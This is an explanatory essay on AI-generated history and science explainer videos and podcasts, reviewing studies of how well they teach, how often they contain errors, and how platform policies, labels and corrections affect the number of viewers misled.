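Suppose a beginner who is paying attention takes in half of the claims and notices 15% of the errors among them. Even if distraction stopped this person noticing any errors, they would end up with more false beliefs only if they still took in more than 42.5% of the claims. Whatever share of claims such a beginner normally takes in, distraction leaves them worse off only if it reduces that share by less than 15%. An hour of half-attentive listening probably gives such beginners fewer false beliefs than an hour of close attention.

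Distraction affects people who know the subject differently, because they normally catch more errors. If a historian who usually catches half of the errors caught none while distracted, they would need to take in half as much to end up with the same number of false beliefs.

Distraction could reduce the number of false beliefs a beginner forms, but it may also make each new belief slightly less likely to be true. If the listener notices 15% of the errors, false claims make up about 1.7% of what they take in, compared with 2% if they notice none.

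The largest unknown is how much people take in from narration in the background or at bedtime. Researchers don't seem to have published any study that planted false claims in such narration and then measured what distracted or drowsy listeners believed. The experiments with vowels and treadmills make it plausible that listeners take in much less than attentive viewers during some activities and about as much during others, but they don't provide a figure.

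People also tend to leave background narration on for much longer than they would sit and watch. At the same error rate, someone who watches closely for half an hour hears four or five false claims. If this viewer notices 15% of them and absorbs half of the rest, they absorb about two. Someone who plays the whole three hours while doing chores hears all 27. If this listener notices none of them and absorbs only one in ten, they still absorb two or three.

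## Are AI-made explainers worse teachers than human-made ones?

How much harm an AI-made history video does depends partly on what it replaces, which is more likely to be a human-made video, a web page or sleep than an academic journal. In the few experiments that compare AI-made lessons with human-made ones, people learned about equally well from both. But in the largest experiment, teachers had checked the AI scripts first.

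### The same lesson from a teacher and an avatar

For *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos* (2025), Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues chose four videos that a Zurich university had made for a management course during the pandemic, and made an AI version of each in spring 2023. The topics included keeping a workplace tidy and calculating how much stock to order. ChatGPT wrote the scripts, image models drew the illustrations, and an avatar built from a photograph of the original teacher read the scripts in a synthetic voice. Each video lasted about three minutes.

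The 447 participants, recruited on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, each watched two human-made videos and two AI-made ones, then took an exam with three questions per topic. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three after a human-made video and 1.23 after an AI-made one. They liked the human-made videos slightly more, giving them an average rating of 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for the AI-made ones.

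With this many participants, a difference of more than about a tenth of a point would probably have shown up. But people don't seem to have learned much from either version. Each question had four options, so guessing would average 0.75 out of three, and the average score on one topic was only about 0.9. People who said they already knew the material did slightly worse, which suggests that some of them were clicking through without much thought. So the exam could have missed a difference that would matter to students who were trying to learn.

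The paper also reports that viewers preferred the AI version for two topics and the human version for the other two. This split is probably due more to differences between the two groups of viewers than to the videos. One group saw AI videos on the first and third topics and human-made videos on the second and fourth, while the other group saw the reverse. The first group found the videos easier to understand on all four topics. The researchers recruited the groups two weeks apart, so they may have attracted different people. This difference matters less for the overall result, because each group saw both kinds of video.

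Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos* (2026), 13 engineering students watched a video about fuel cells, presented by either an avatar or a person reading the same script. After one viewing, the avatar group could typically answer five more of the seven questions than before, and the other group 4.5 more. Thirteen people are far too few to establish that the two formats teach equally well, but the paper cites a review of 15 other studies with the same pattern of similar learning and better ratings for human presenters. In *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors*, the type of instructor made no significant difference to performance, although students found the synthetic one distracting and uncomfortable to watch.

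### What the checking changed

Netland and colleagues checked the AI scripts for hallucinations before anyone watched the videos and chose exam questions whose answers appeared in both versions. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant the exam could not measure the effect of a false claim. The results are good evidence that people can learn from a synthetic teacher reading an accurate script, but they offer very little evidence about channels that publish AI scripts without checking them.

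The pictures needed more correction than the scripts. When the researchers asked for illustrations of "operations" management, the image models produced photographs of surgery. A channel that generates hundreds of pictures per video without checking them would publish some mistakes like this.

The human-made videos had taken roughly 16 to 28 hours each. The AI versions took three or four on average, including the checks, which is still more than an hour of work per minute of video. At that rate, a three-hour sleep video would take 180 to 240 hours. Today's tools would make the assembly much faster, but someone who finishes such a video in a day can't be checking it as carefully as the Zurich team did.

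If AI-made videos teach as well as human-made ones, they presumably teach false claims equally well, so similar exam scores are reassuring only if the script is correct. In Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's study, viewers of a physics video that taught a false theory learned it at least as readily as the other group learned the correct one.

### Learning from document-grounded podcasts

Most studies of AI-made podcasts compare them with reading, not with podcasts made by people. *A Randomised Educational Study Comparing Reading and Podcast-Based Learning* (Mifsud, 2026) tested 106 nursing students in Malta on preventing heart disease. Half listened to a podcast generated by NotebookLM, and the others read the material it was based on. Mifsud had told the tool not to add facts or examples, and an academic reviewed everything it produced.

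The podcast group's average score rose from 71 to 85 out of 100, and the reading group's from 69 to 81. The difference between the groups after the lesson was not statistically significant, and even the podcast group's small lead may be misleading. The spread of the readers' scores (their standard deviation) rose from 11 to 25, which could mean that a few students barely attempted the second test. Four scores of zero would be enough to explain the increase, and the other readers would then have averaged 88, above the podcast group's 85.

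*PAIGE* (2024) tested 180 American college students, who spent about 11 minutes either reading a textbook chapter or listening to an AI-made podcast based on it. Some students heard a general podcast, while others heard one tailored to their interests, which might use concert tickets to explain rewards to a K-pop fan. The table shows the average scores on a ten-question test.

| Subject | Textbook | General podcast | Personalised podcast |
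|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 5.95 | 5.85 | 7.30 |
| Psychology | 4.80 | 4.75 | 5.70 |
| American government | 7.15 | 6.10 | 6.70 |

Students found both kinds of podcast more appealing than the textbook, but they didn't learn more from the general one. Most published explainers resemble the general podcast, since their makers don't know who will be listening. The personalised podcast had a clear advantage only in philosophy, and each average comes from 20 students. The test is still a slightly better check on accuracy than the Zurich exam. Its questions came from the textbook's publisher and the podcast generator didn't have access to them, so students would have lost marks if their podcast garbled a tested point.

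Podcasts made by people don't always teach better than written text either. In *Impact of a Residency-Run Emergency Medicine Podcast Summary on Learning Retention*, trainee doctors recorded summaries of their weekly teaching conference for one another, and quiz scores were about the same as with the existing written summary.

Studies also differ in what they mean by an AI-generated podcast. Joshi, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Ears for examinations*, gave six revision podcasts to students at two Indian medical colleges. People prepared and finalised the scripts, using language models only to help with formatting, and two senior teachers checked each one before a synthetic voice read it. The study therefore didn't test how well AI-written scripts teach. The 239 students in the analysis made small to medium gains, which lasted a month at one college and faded at the other. There was no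 comparison group and the students answered the same 60 questions each time, so it is unclear how much the podcasts contributed.

### What experts hear in the podcasts

Specialists who listen to AI-generated podcasts about research in their own field tend to be impressed, but they also find mistakes. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) describes a study in which Philip Moons, who edits a nursing journal, sent NotebookLM podcasts about ten of its articles to the researchers who wrote them, without telling them that AI had made the podcasts. Most said the podcasts were reliable, and five said they would be surprised to learn that they were AI-generated. They also noticed some inaccuracies, missing context, misused medical terms and findings hyped as "groundbreaking".

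A test on planetary science seems less favourable to AI-made explainers. Pittwire's *AI-generated 'podcasts' are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher* (2026) reports that Ian Flynn and Sean Peters made podcasts from three papers about volcanoes on Mars and found errors in all of them, always at the end. One podcast moved from the discovery of a volcanic feature to discussing liquid water and possible life on Mars, neither of which was in the paper. Other errors were subtle enough that a non-expert could easily miss them.

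The format may affect where the errors appear. Rettberg found that the hosts usually finish by asking what the listener thinks or urging them to stay curious. A model that has to end a discussion of lava with a big open question may well bring up life on Mars, regardless of the paper's content.

The two evaluations are compatible because neither counted claims. A 12-minute podcast with one claim per 20 words contains about 90 claims at an ordinary speaking pace. If two were false, the podcast would be 98% accurate, and a specialist could truthfully call it reliable or say that it contained errors.

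All ten nursing authors thought that patients and the general public would be the best audience, but they are also the least likely to notice a misused medical term. In *AI Health Podcasts Are Multiplying Faster Than Anyone Can Check Them*, Gounder argues that the 5 to 10% that AI gets wrong is the most important part, because AI drops caveats and hardly ever tells people when to see a doctor. A missing caveat is hard to measure, since each remaining sentence can be true. Mayo Clinic's *AI-Generated Podcasts for Patient Education* describes a study to check podcasts made from patient leaflets and similar material, which should give a better idea of how often caveats go missing.

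### Losing the original context

Some of the faults Rettberg found would not appear in a count of false statements either. One of her test documents was a rude Norwegian joke about a man who wishes for an insatiable *mus*, which can mean "mouse" or "vagina". The hosts missed the pun and explained the joke as a fable about being careful what you wish for. Another was a blog post about rap in African American Vernacular English. The hosts put even its direct quotations into standard American English.

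An AI-generated podcast about Jane Marcet's chemistry book left out the book's teaching method. In the book, a teacher corrects her pupils' mistakes and builds up each idea step by step. The podcast jumped between fairly random topics, linked them with phrases such as "here's the real kicker", and presented everything as equally mind-blowing. A listener could learn correct facts about the book without learning how it teaches chemistry.

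Rettberg chose these documents because they were far from the American mainstream, so they are likely to show the problem at its worst. She didn't compare the hosts with human presenters, and an American podcaster working from a translation would probably have missed the pun too. But the synthetic hosts always sounded as if they understood, while a human presenter might have asked a Norwegian for help.

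### How accurate are human-made videos?

People who make videos also get things wrong, as in the simpleclub physics video, the Hollywood films that changed historical events and the BBC's wrong date for Chernobyl. Much of what people watch online falls well short of the careful historian's work that critics often compare AI videos with. *Time to listen*, an article about podcasts on sleep science, warns that podcasts vary widely in accuracy because they are easy to make, and that sponsors may influence the health advice in them. Mifsud cites a 2022 study by Zhang and co-authors in which universities and professional societies produced fewer than 10% of health podcasts.

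None of this establishes an error rate. The biochemistry audit can't supply one, because Jones and colleagues only catalogued errors in the videos they thought were AI-made. The roughly 1,000 other videos may also have contained errors like "quaternary proteins". They justify focusing on AI partly by its volume, and expect AI slop to make up most low-quality video before long. That would be a good reason to study it, but it isn't evidence that human-made videos are more accurate.

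Specialists could settle this with a blind comparison of AI-made and human-made videos on the same topics. To tell a 2% error rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence, they would need to check about 2,300 claims from each kind of video, or more if errors cluster. At five minutes per claim, the checking would take about 385 hours, or roughly ten weeks for one historian. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect unchecked AI scripts to be less accurate than those of a careful researcher like Pete Kelly, but not to assume they are less accurate than the average human-made video.

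### Does cheap narration reach new people?

Defenders of AI-made explainers argue that they can serve people and subjects that nobody served before. This is plausible because if a podcast episode pays for itself with 20 listeners, a publisher can afford to cover a subject that interests almost nobody. Moons hopes that AI podcasts will bring research to people who don't read scientific journals, and Joshi and colleagues see them as a way for medical colleges with little money to produce revision material.

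In practice, though, bulk publishers have little reason to look for neglected subjects. Inception Point picks topics from search trends, and the sleep channels cover Pompeii and medieval peasants, which already had plenty of videos. When Jones and colleagues searched YouTube for "how do enzymes work", they found 114 different videos, so a student had plenty to choose from without AI. The Indian students had already attended lectures on all six podcast topics, so the podcasts mainly let them revise while commuting.

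The case for access is stronger when learners would otherwise have no course in their language. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), a review of AI in free online courses, describes avatars that deliver a teacher's course in several languages, with a cloned voice and matching lip movements. It also warns of impersonation and misrepresentation. A teacher who doesn't speak Hindi can't tell whether their Hindi-speaking avatar is teaching the right thing, so the learners with the fewest alternatives may also get the lessons that are checked least.

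These studies show that AI makes lessons much cheaper to produce, but they didn't measure how many learners would otherwise have had no lesson at all. Publishing a video also doesn't guarantee an audience, as most of the 143 Jonestown videos had fewer than 100 views.

### Does it push out researched work?

Kelly fears the opposite effect, that videos made in a day will crowd out those that take months of research. 404 Media described AI videos in a headline as "drowning out real history". They did take over the reporter's homepage, but someone who wants a voice to fall asleep to might never have chosen a carefully researched documentary, in which case the AI video replaced another sleep video or silence.

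AI videos displace researched work only if people watch less of it than they otherwise would, or if its makers give up. View counts for AI videos measure neither. Adavia Davis's story of the student's Second World War channel illustrates how displacement could happen, but he didn't say what became of the channel. YouTube could test this with its own data by checking whether human-made channels lost more viewers in subjects that AI producers entered early than in those they entered late.

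The concern is still reasonable, because a video that cost $60 to make can lose most of its audience and still make money, while one that took six months may no longer be worth making after a much smaller drop in viewers.

Kelly's other complaint, that AI videos repeat a simplified past, has better support. Their scripts include myths from the web, and Rettberg's podcasts were similar to one another. Films and popular books simplify history too, but in ways that vary with who makes them. If thousands of channels use the same few models, viewers may hear the same simplified version from all of them.

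### Who answers for a mistake

Critics also object that an AI-made video has no author who is responsible for it. Jones and colleagues build this objection into their definition of slop. In their view, a maker shows care by working to get the material right and by having some personal or professional stake in the result. They count AI-made material without both as slop, even if it is accurate.

Having someone who vouches for the content seems to matter more when judging a channel than when judging a single video. A true sentence about enzymes teaches the same thing whoever published it, but someone with a reputation to lose has a reason to check the next script and to correct the last one when a viewer points out a mistake. Inception Point releases most of its episodes before anyone on the team has listened to them, so nobody can vouch for what a particular episode contains.

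However, using AI doesn't have to remove the author. The Zurich avatars had the faces of real teachers, whose department had checked the scripts, while plenty of human-made channels are anonymous. A name can also give false reassurance. Moons's ten authors wanted any published podcast to acknowledge them and cite their article. That would help listeners find the source, but it could make the authors seem responsible for mistakes they had never seen.

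## What reduces the number of people misled?

A correction made before publication protects everyone who later watches the video. One made after publication has to reach each viewer separately, and it helps only those who notice and remember it. Later remedies tend to be weaker, although a few do surprisingly well in experiments.

### Fixing the script

A producer can give the language model good sources and tell it to use only those. Software can then compare the script with those sources and rewrite any unsupported passages, as Dutta and colleagues' repair method does for podcasts.

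A script can only be as accurate as its sources. One based on an academic history of medieval wages would leave little for the model to make up, but one based on popular websites would repeat their myths. The amount of good source material also limits how long a video can be. Reading a 12,000-word chapter aloud takes about 80 minutes, so a producer who wants six hours needs several such chapters or has to let the model generate the rest without a source.

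Checking all 1,350 claims in a three-hour script by hand would take a historian about 112 hours, but automatic checking could shorten the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a program catches 80% of the 27 false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It would flag about 88 claims, which a historian could check in just over seven hours. A producer without a historian could delete all 88, which would remove less than 7% of the script's claims and leave about five false ones. Few other remedies would remove as many errors from a $60 video.

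Automatic checkers miss some kinds of errors, however, including common web myths and mistakes in the pictures. Human reviewers miss errors too, as Hogne missed the railway in his plague town.

Review also achieves nothing if the publisher ignores it, as The Washington Post's product team did when it recommended launching the paper's podcasts.

### Cutting off the advertising money

Producers have little reason to check their scripts as long as errors don't reduce their income. YouTube could change this through its Partner Program, which gives creators a share of advertising revenue, but the program's rules mostly concern originality rather than accuracy.

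Under the July 2025 wording of YouTube's policy on "inauthentic content", a channel could earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell that its content differed from video to video. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), YouTube replaced that category in July 2026 with three narrower ones: generic or repetitive videos, "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos that rely on shock or emotional manipulation, and AI personas that pose as human experts on sensitive topics. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said in an interview that the underlying policy had not changed, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*.

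A channel could follow these rules and still publish a different, lively and wrong account of medieval life every week, while an accurate series that looked mass-produced could lose its income. The rules forbid some deception, such as realistic pictures of a celebrity's death that never happened. They also bar an AI "doctor" who gives health advice from earning money, but their examples don't include an AI "historian". Prioritizing health is sensible because bad medical advice can injure people, but it leaves most errors in history and science videos outside the rules.

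YouTube's rules could still reduce the number of false claims indirectly. They deny advertising income to AI-generated videos that use generic templates and add none of the creator's own insight. Many sleep channels could fall into this group, so strict enforcement would remove income from videos with unchecked scripts, along with some accurate ones.

YouTube's standards for children's videos address errors more directly. They describe a video as "deceptively educational" if it is presented as teaching something, such as colours or numbers, but shows incorrect or unhelpful information. The song in which "green means right" seems a clear example. A video that breaks these standards may lose some or all of its advertising income, and YouTube may suspend a channel from the Partner Program for focusing heavily on such material.

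Enforcement is harder. When The New York Times sent YouTube five channels as examples of AI-made children's content, the company suspended all five from the Partner Program, which also blocked them from YouTube Kids, and removed three realistic-looking AI videos from the Kids app. According to Lajka, YouTube also took down a video of animals that fled and changed colour after an injection, but similar videos stayed up on the same channel. YouTube evidently thought its existing rules covered these cases, but it acted only after journalists had found them.

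The volume of uploads helps explain this. YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter. Watching just 30 seconds of each would take about 21,000 people working eight hours a day. YouTube's reviewers therefore focus on parts of a channel, including its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time. This could catch a channel that posts the same video repeatedly, but a reviewer would have to know some history to catch a wrong wage.

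Viewer reports may not help much. Halprin said that Partner Program decisions depend on the channel as a whole, not on how many times anyone has flagged a video. Creators suspended from the program have 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days. Losing advertising income doesn't remove a video, because separate rules govern what people may publish. YouTube closes some channels, but Tubefilter (2026) reports that new ones appear faster than YouTube can deal with them.

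Still, the money probably matters more to bulk producers than the loss of any single video. A three-month suspension would be a serious problem for someone with Adavia Davis's monthly costs of $6,500, but it would matter less to a producer who could spread the same output over dozens of channels.

Stricter enforcement can also hurt careful creators. Constantin reports that some people who make their own videos but never appear on camera complain that YouTube's campaign against slop has penalised them. YouTube has tested a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Viewers can probably recognise some repetitive or irritating videos, but their ratings are unlikely to identify false ones. In Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's experiment, people were about as satisfied with a video that taught false physics as with the correct version.

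### What an AI label tells viewers

YouTube's disclosure rules mostly cover realistic pictures and sound. When the company introduced them in 2024, it exempted AI-written scripts and clearly unrealistic material such as animation (*How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*). Most labels appeared only in the description, which viewers had to expand. Quartz (2026) reports that only videos on sensitive subjects such as health or news carried a more visible label. The Times also found that creators often failed to disclose realistic AI visuals.

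In May 2026, YouTube made its label for realistic AI content harder to miss by placing it directly below the player on long videos and on top of the picture on Shorts, according to *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. If a creator doesn't disclose AI use but YouTube's software detects a significant amount of photorealistic AI material, YouTube adds the label itself. Creators can usually remove a mistaken label, but not if they made the content with YouTube's own AI tools or if the file carries data identifying it as fully AI-generated.

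These changes help with undisclosed realistic video but do little for most explainers. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators still don't have to disclose that AI wrote a script, and labels on animated videos may appear only in the expanded description. A realistic reconstruction of Pompeii needs a prominent label even if it is accurate, while a six-hour history narration with an AI-written script and painted-looking pictures may need none. The current rules do require disclosure of AI-generated music if it is the main focus of a video, which may cover some nursery songs, though parents would probably have to open the description to see the label.

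Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* points out that musicians who want to avoid the prominent label have a reason to choose animation. People who make explainers have the same reason. The incentive may be weak, though, since YouTube says a label does not limit a video's audience or earnings.

TikTok also requires creators to label realistic AI-generated material, and it told the Times that it was testing ways for users to see less AI content. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, which the law defines to include realistic pictures of existing places and objects.

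A separate rule in the Act requires publishers to disclose that AI wrote a text if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Unlike YouTube's label, this exemption gives publishers a reason to review their material. But it is unclear whether a narrated script counts as published text, or whether a topic like a medieval thatcher's wages is a matter of public interest.

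Even if a law covered every explainer, viewers couldn't tell from a "Made with AI" label whether a particular claim was false, because the label only describes how the video was made. Some viewers believed the Chinese clips about moon gods even though the clips were labeled.

A label could also make people trust the whole video less. If 2% of a script's claims are false and the label makes a viewer equally suspicious of every claim, the viewer will reject 49 true claims for every false one.

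Bell and colleagues' experiments with "Advertising" labels suggest how people might respond, since that label also describes where a claim comes from. Even with a label on each claim, people who simply read the claims did not rate the advertising ones significantly lower. Whether 20% or 60% of the claims were advertising also made no significant difference, so people were not noticeably more careful when more of the material was untrustworthy.

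The "Advertising" label did have a small effect in the second experiment, where people judged the truth of each claim as they read it. Labels may therefore help people who are already asking whether a claim is true. But the claims were about invented products, and AI labels could work differently because people view AI differently from advertising.

Labels can still help people choose what to watch. An AI label can prompt someone who wants a researched history of Pompeii to look for the author and sources, or to pick another video.

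### Saying which claim is false

Information about a specific claim works much better. Ye and colleagues found that a veracity cue (any signal that a claim is true or false) can change the illusory truth effect. Without a cue, the average effect of repetition was g = 0.43. With a cue that the claim was false, the effect reversed to g = −0.18, so people rated repeated claims as slightly less true than new ones.

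The size of the change depended on the kind of cue.

| Cue that the claim is false | Change in the repetition effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after all the claims | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| Correction straight after the claim | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Source known to be unreliable | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
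| Label | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

The paper does not make clear what these figures compare. They are probably changes relative to claims without a cue, because their average, weighted by the number of results, is about −0.68, close to the −0.66 the paper gives for the overall difference between false cues and no cue. If so, a correction more than cancels the usual effect of repetition, while a label leaves it roughly unchanged.

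The estimate for labels rests on only five results, and its interval is wide enough to include a modest benefit. The wording of a label may also matter a great deal. Ye and colleagues mention research in which the label "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" had little effect, but a more explicit label such as "false" eliminated the repetition effect.

The results for unreliable sources are hard to apply to explainers. In some of these experiments, people learned that one speaker's statements were all false, so they could identify a false statement by the speaker's voice alone. Viewers can't do this with an explainer channel whose claims are 98% true and all read by the same narrator. The story experiments with the absent-minded Wanda are probably more realistic, and her bad reputation only partly protected readers.

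Repetition had a larger effect on claims accompanied by cues that they were true (0.70) than on claims without such cues, although the difference did not hold up in every version of the analysis. If a platform gave some videos a "fact-checked" badge, the badge might strengthen viewers' belief in any errors the checkers missed.

Corrections work best, but somebody has to find the error first and then reach the people who heard it. A note under the video mostly reaches new viewers. YouTube keeps a record of what signed-in users play, so it could in principle show them a correction the next time they open the app. It would need a trustworthy way to decide which corrections to send. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections can work without making people believe the claim they repeat, so the risk of spreading the error is a weak objection.

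Teachers can do this more easily, because they know who watched the video and will see them again. A five-minute clip contains about 38 claims at the rate assumed for the three-hour script. Looking them all up would take about three hours, but a teacher who knows the subject would need to check only a few. The film experiments suggest that the teacher should tell the class exactly what is wrong in the clip, before or after showing it, instead of giving a general warning.

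General warnings also did little in the illusory truth research. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that warned people that some statements might be false and studies that did not, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final judgement. Bell and colleagues cite one exception, in which people were told that a relatively large share of the statements were false. A producer could not honestly give that warning about a script with a 2% error rate. The usual notice that AI can make mistakes is accurate, but it gives viewers no reason to doubt one sentence more than another.

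### Asking viewers to think, and scripts that admit doubt

Another approach is to get people to judge claims as they hear them. Asking people whether a statement is true when they first encounter it nearly removes the effect of repetition (see the earlier figures). An explainer video could pause now and then to ask viewers whether they believe what they have just heard.

Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim store something like a "true" or "false" tag with it. When they meet the claim again, they can sometimes recall the tag, so they rely less on how familiar the claim feels. Such memories are fragile, which would explain why the benefit fades. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the repetition effect had returned after a week. Asking viewers once whether a claim is true would therefore do little to protect them if they hear the same myth in another video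 a month later.

Asking whether a claim is true also doesn't give viewers the knowledge to answer. A beginner who considers whether a thatcher earned fourpence a day may avoid finding the figure truer merely because it is familiar, but could still judge it to be true. For most explainers, "How does the narrator know this?" would probably be a more useful question than "Is this true?", because viewers can notice a missing source without knowing any history.

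Changes to the script could somewhat reduce the number of viewers misled. In Li, Song and colleagues' 2026 chatbot study, shorter answers and constant expressions of uncertainty each helped somewhat. But the chatbot expressed the same doubt about right and wrong answers, so people could not tell from its wording which ones to reject.

A better script would express doubt only where there is a reason for it. For example, it could state the year of Anne Boleyn's execution plainly and then add that a remark by her executioner comes from a single late source. Ye and colleagues' results for doubtful wording suggest that listeners would respond to this. But the language model would have to identify its own weak claims, and the usual tests reward confident guessing. A separate checking program could help by marking claims for which it finds no source, so the scriptwriter can cut them or add a warning.

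Spoken doubt has a practical advantage over a written label, because people can hear it while they cook with the phone in another room.

### Viewers who are half asleep or three years old

Most remedies for viewers depend on them being awake, able to read and able to look something up. Someone falling asleep with the phone face down will not see a label under the player, and a question from the narrator might only wake them. A correction the next morning could work if they remember the claim, but many listeners won't know which parts they heard.

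People who fall asleep to narration can turn off autoplay so that an unknown channel doesn't follow the one they chose. They can also set a sleep timer to limit how much they hear if they wake in the night. Those who only want a calm voice could listen to a novel, which they would be less likely to take as history.

Three-year-olds depend even more on other people's decisions. In April 2026 the campaign group Fairplay sent YouTube a letter signed by 135 organisations and about 100 experts. The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026) reports that the signatories asked for labels on all AI-generated content but argued that many young viewers could not read or understand them. They therefore also wanted YouTube to ban AI-generated content from YouTube Kids, stop recommending it to anyone under 18, and give parents a way to switch it off.

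YouTube replied that it already limited AI-generated content on the Kids app to a small set of high-quality channels and was developing labels for the app. The realistic videos the Times found there suggest the limit did not always work. A complete ban would be simpler to explain, but it would also exclude good programmes and would not stop human-made errors. Ying Xu's work with PBS Kids shows that AI can help teach children when people design the lesson.

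YouTube lets parents choose a content setting and block individual videos or whole channels, and it announced time limits for Shorts in early 2026. Blocking one channel at a time is slow when a single channel can post 50 videos a day and others like it keep appearing. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, YouTube still had no setting to block all AI content. Some parents instead make playlists of videos they have checked. This takes more effort at first, but small children like repetition, so a short list can last a long time.

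California has banned companies from serving certain feeds to under-16s, an approach that doesn't require children to do anything. Rijo (2026), in *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube*, reports that companies could face fines of up to $50,000 per affected child from January 2027. Google has sued to stop the law, arguing that choosing the next video is a form of publishing. If the law survives, it could protect children from what happened in the BBC's test, where watching a genuine science video led to a false one. It could also make good science videos harder for children to find.

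A rule based on the account holder's age might miss the youngest viewers, who often use a parent's account. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, told the Times that she played YouTube on her own account for her two-year-old while she made dinner. The girl soon learned to scroll through Shorts. Sims later found disturbing videos in the watch history, some of them AI-generated, and removed the app from the iPad.
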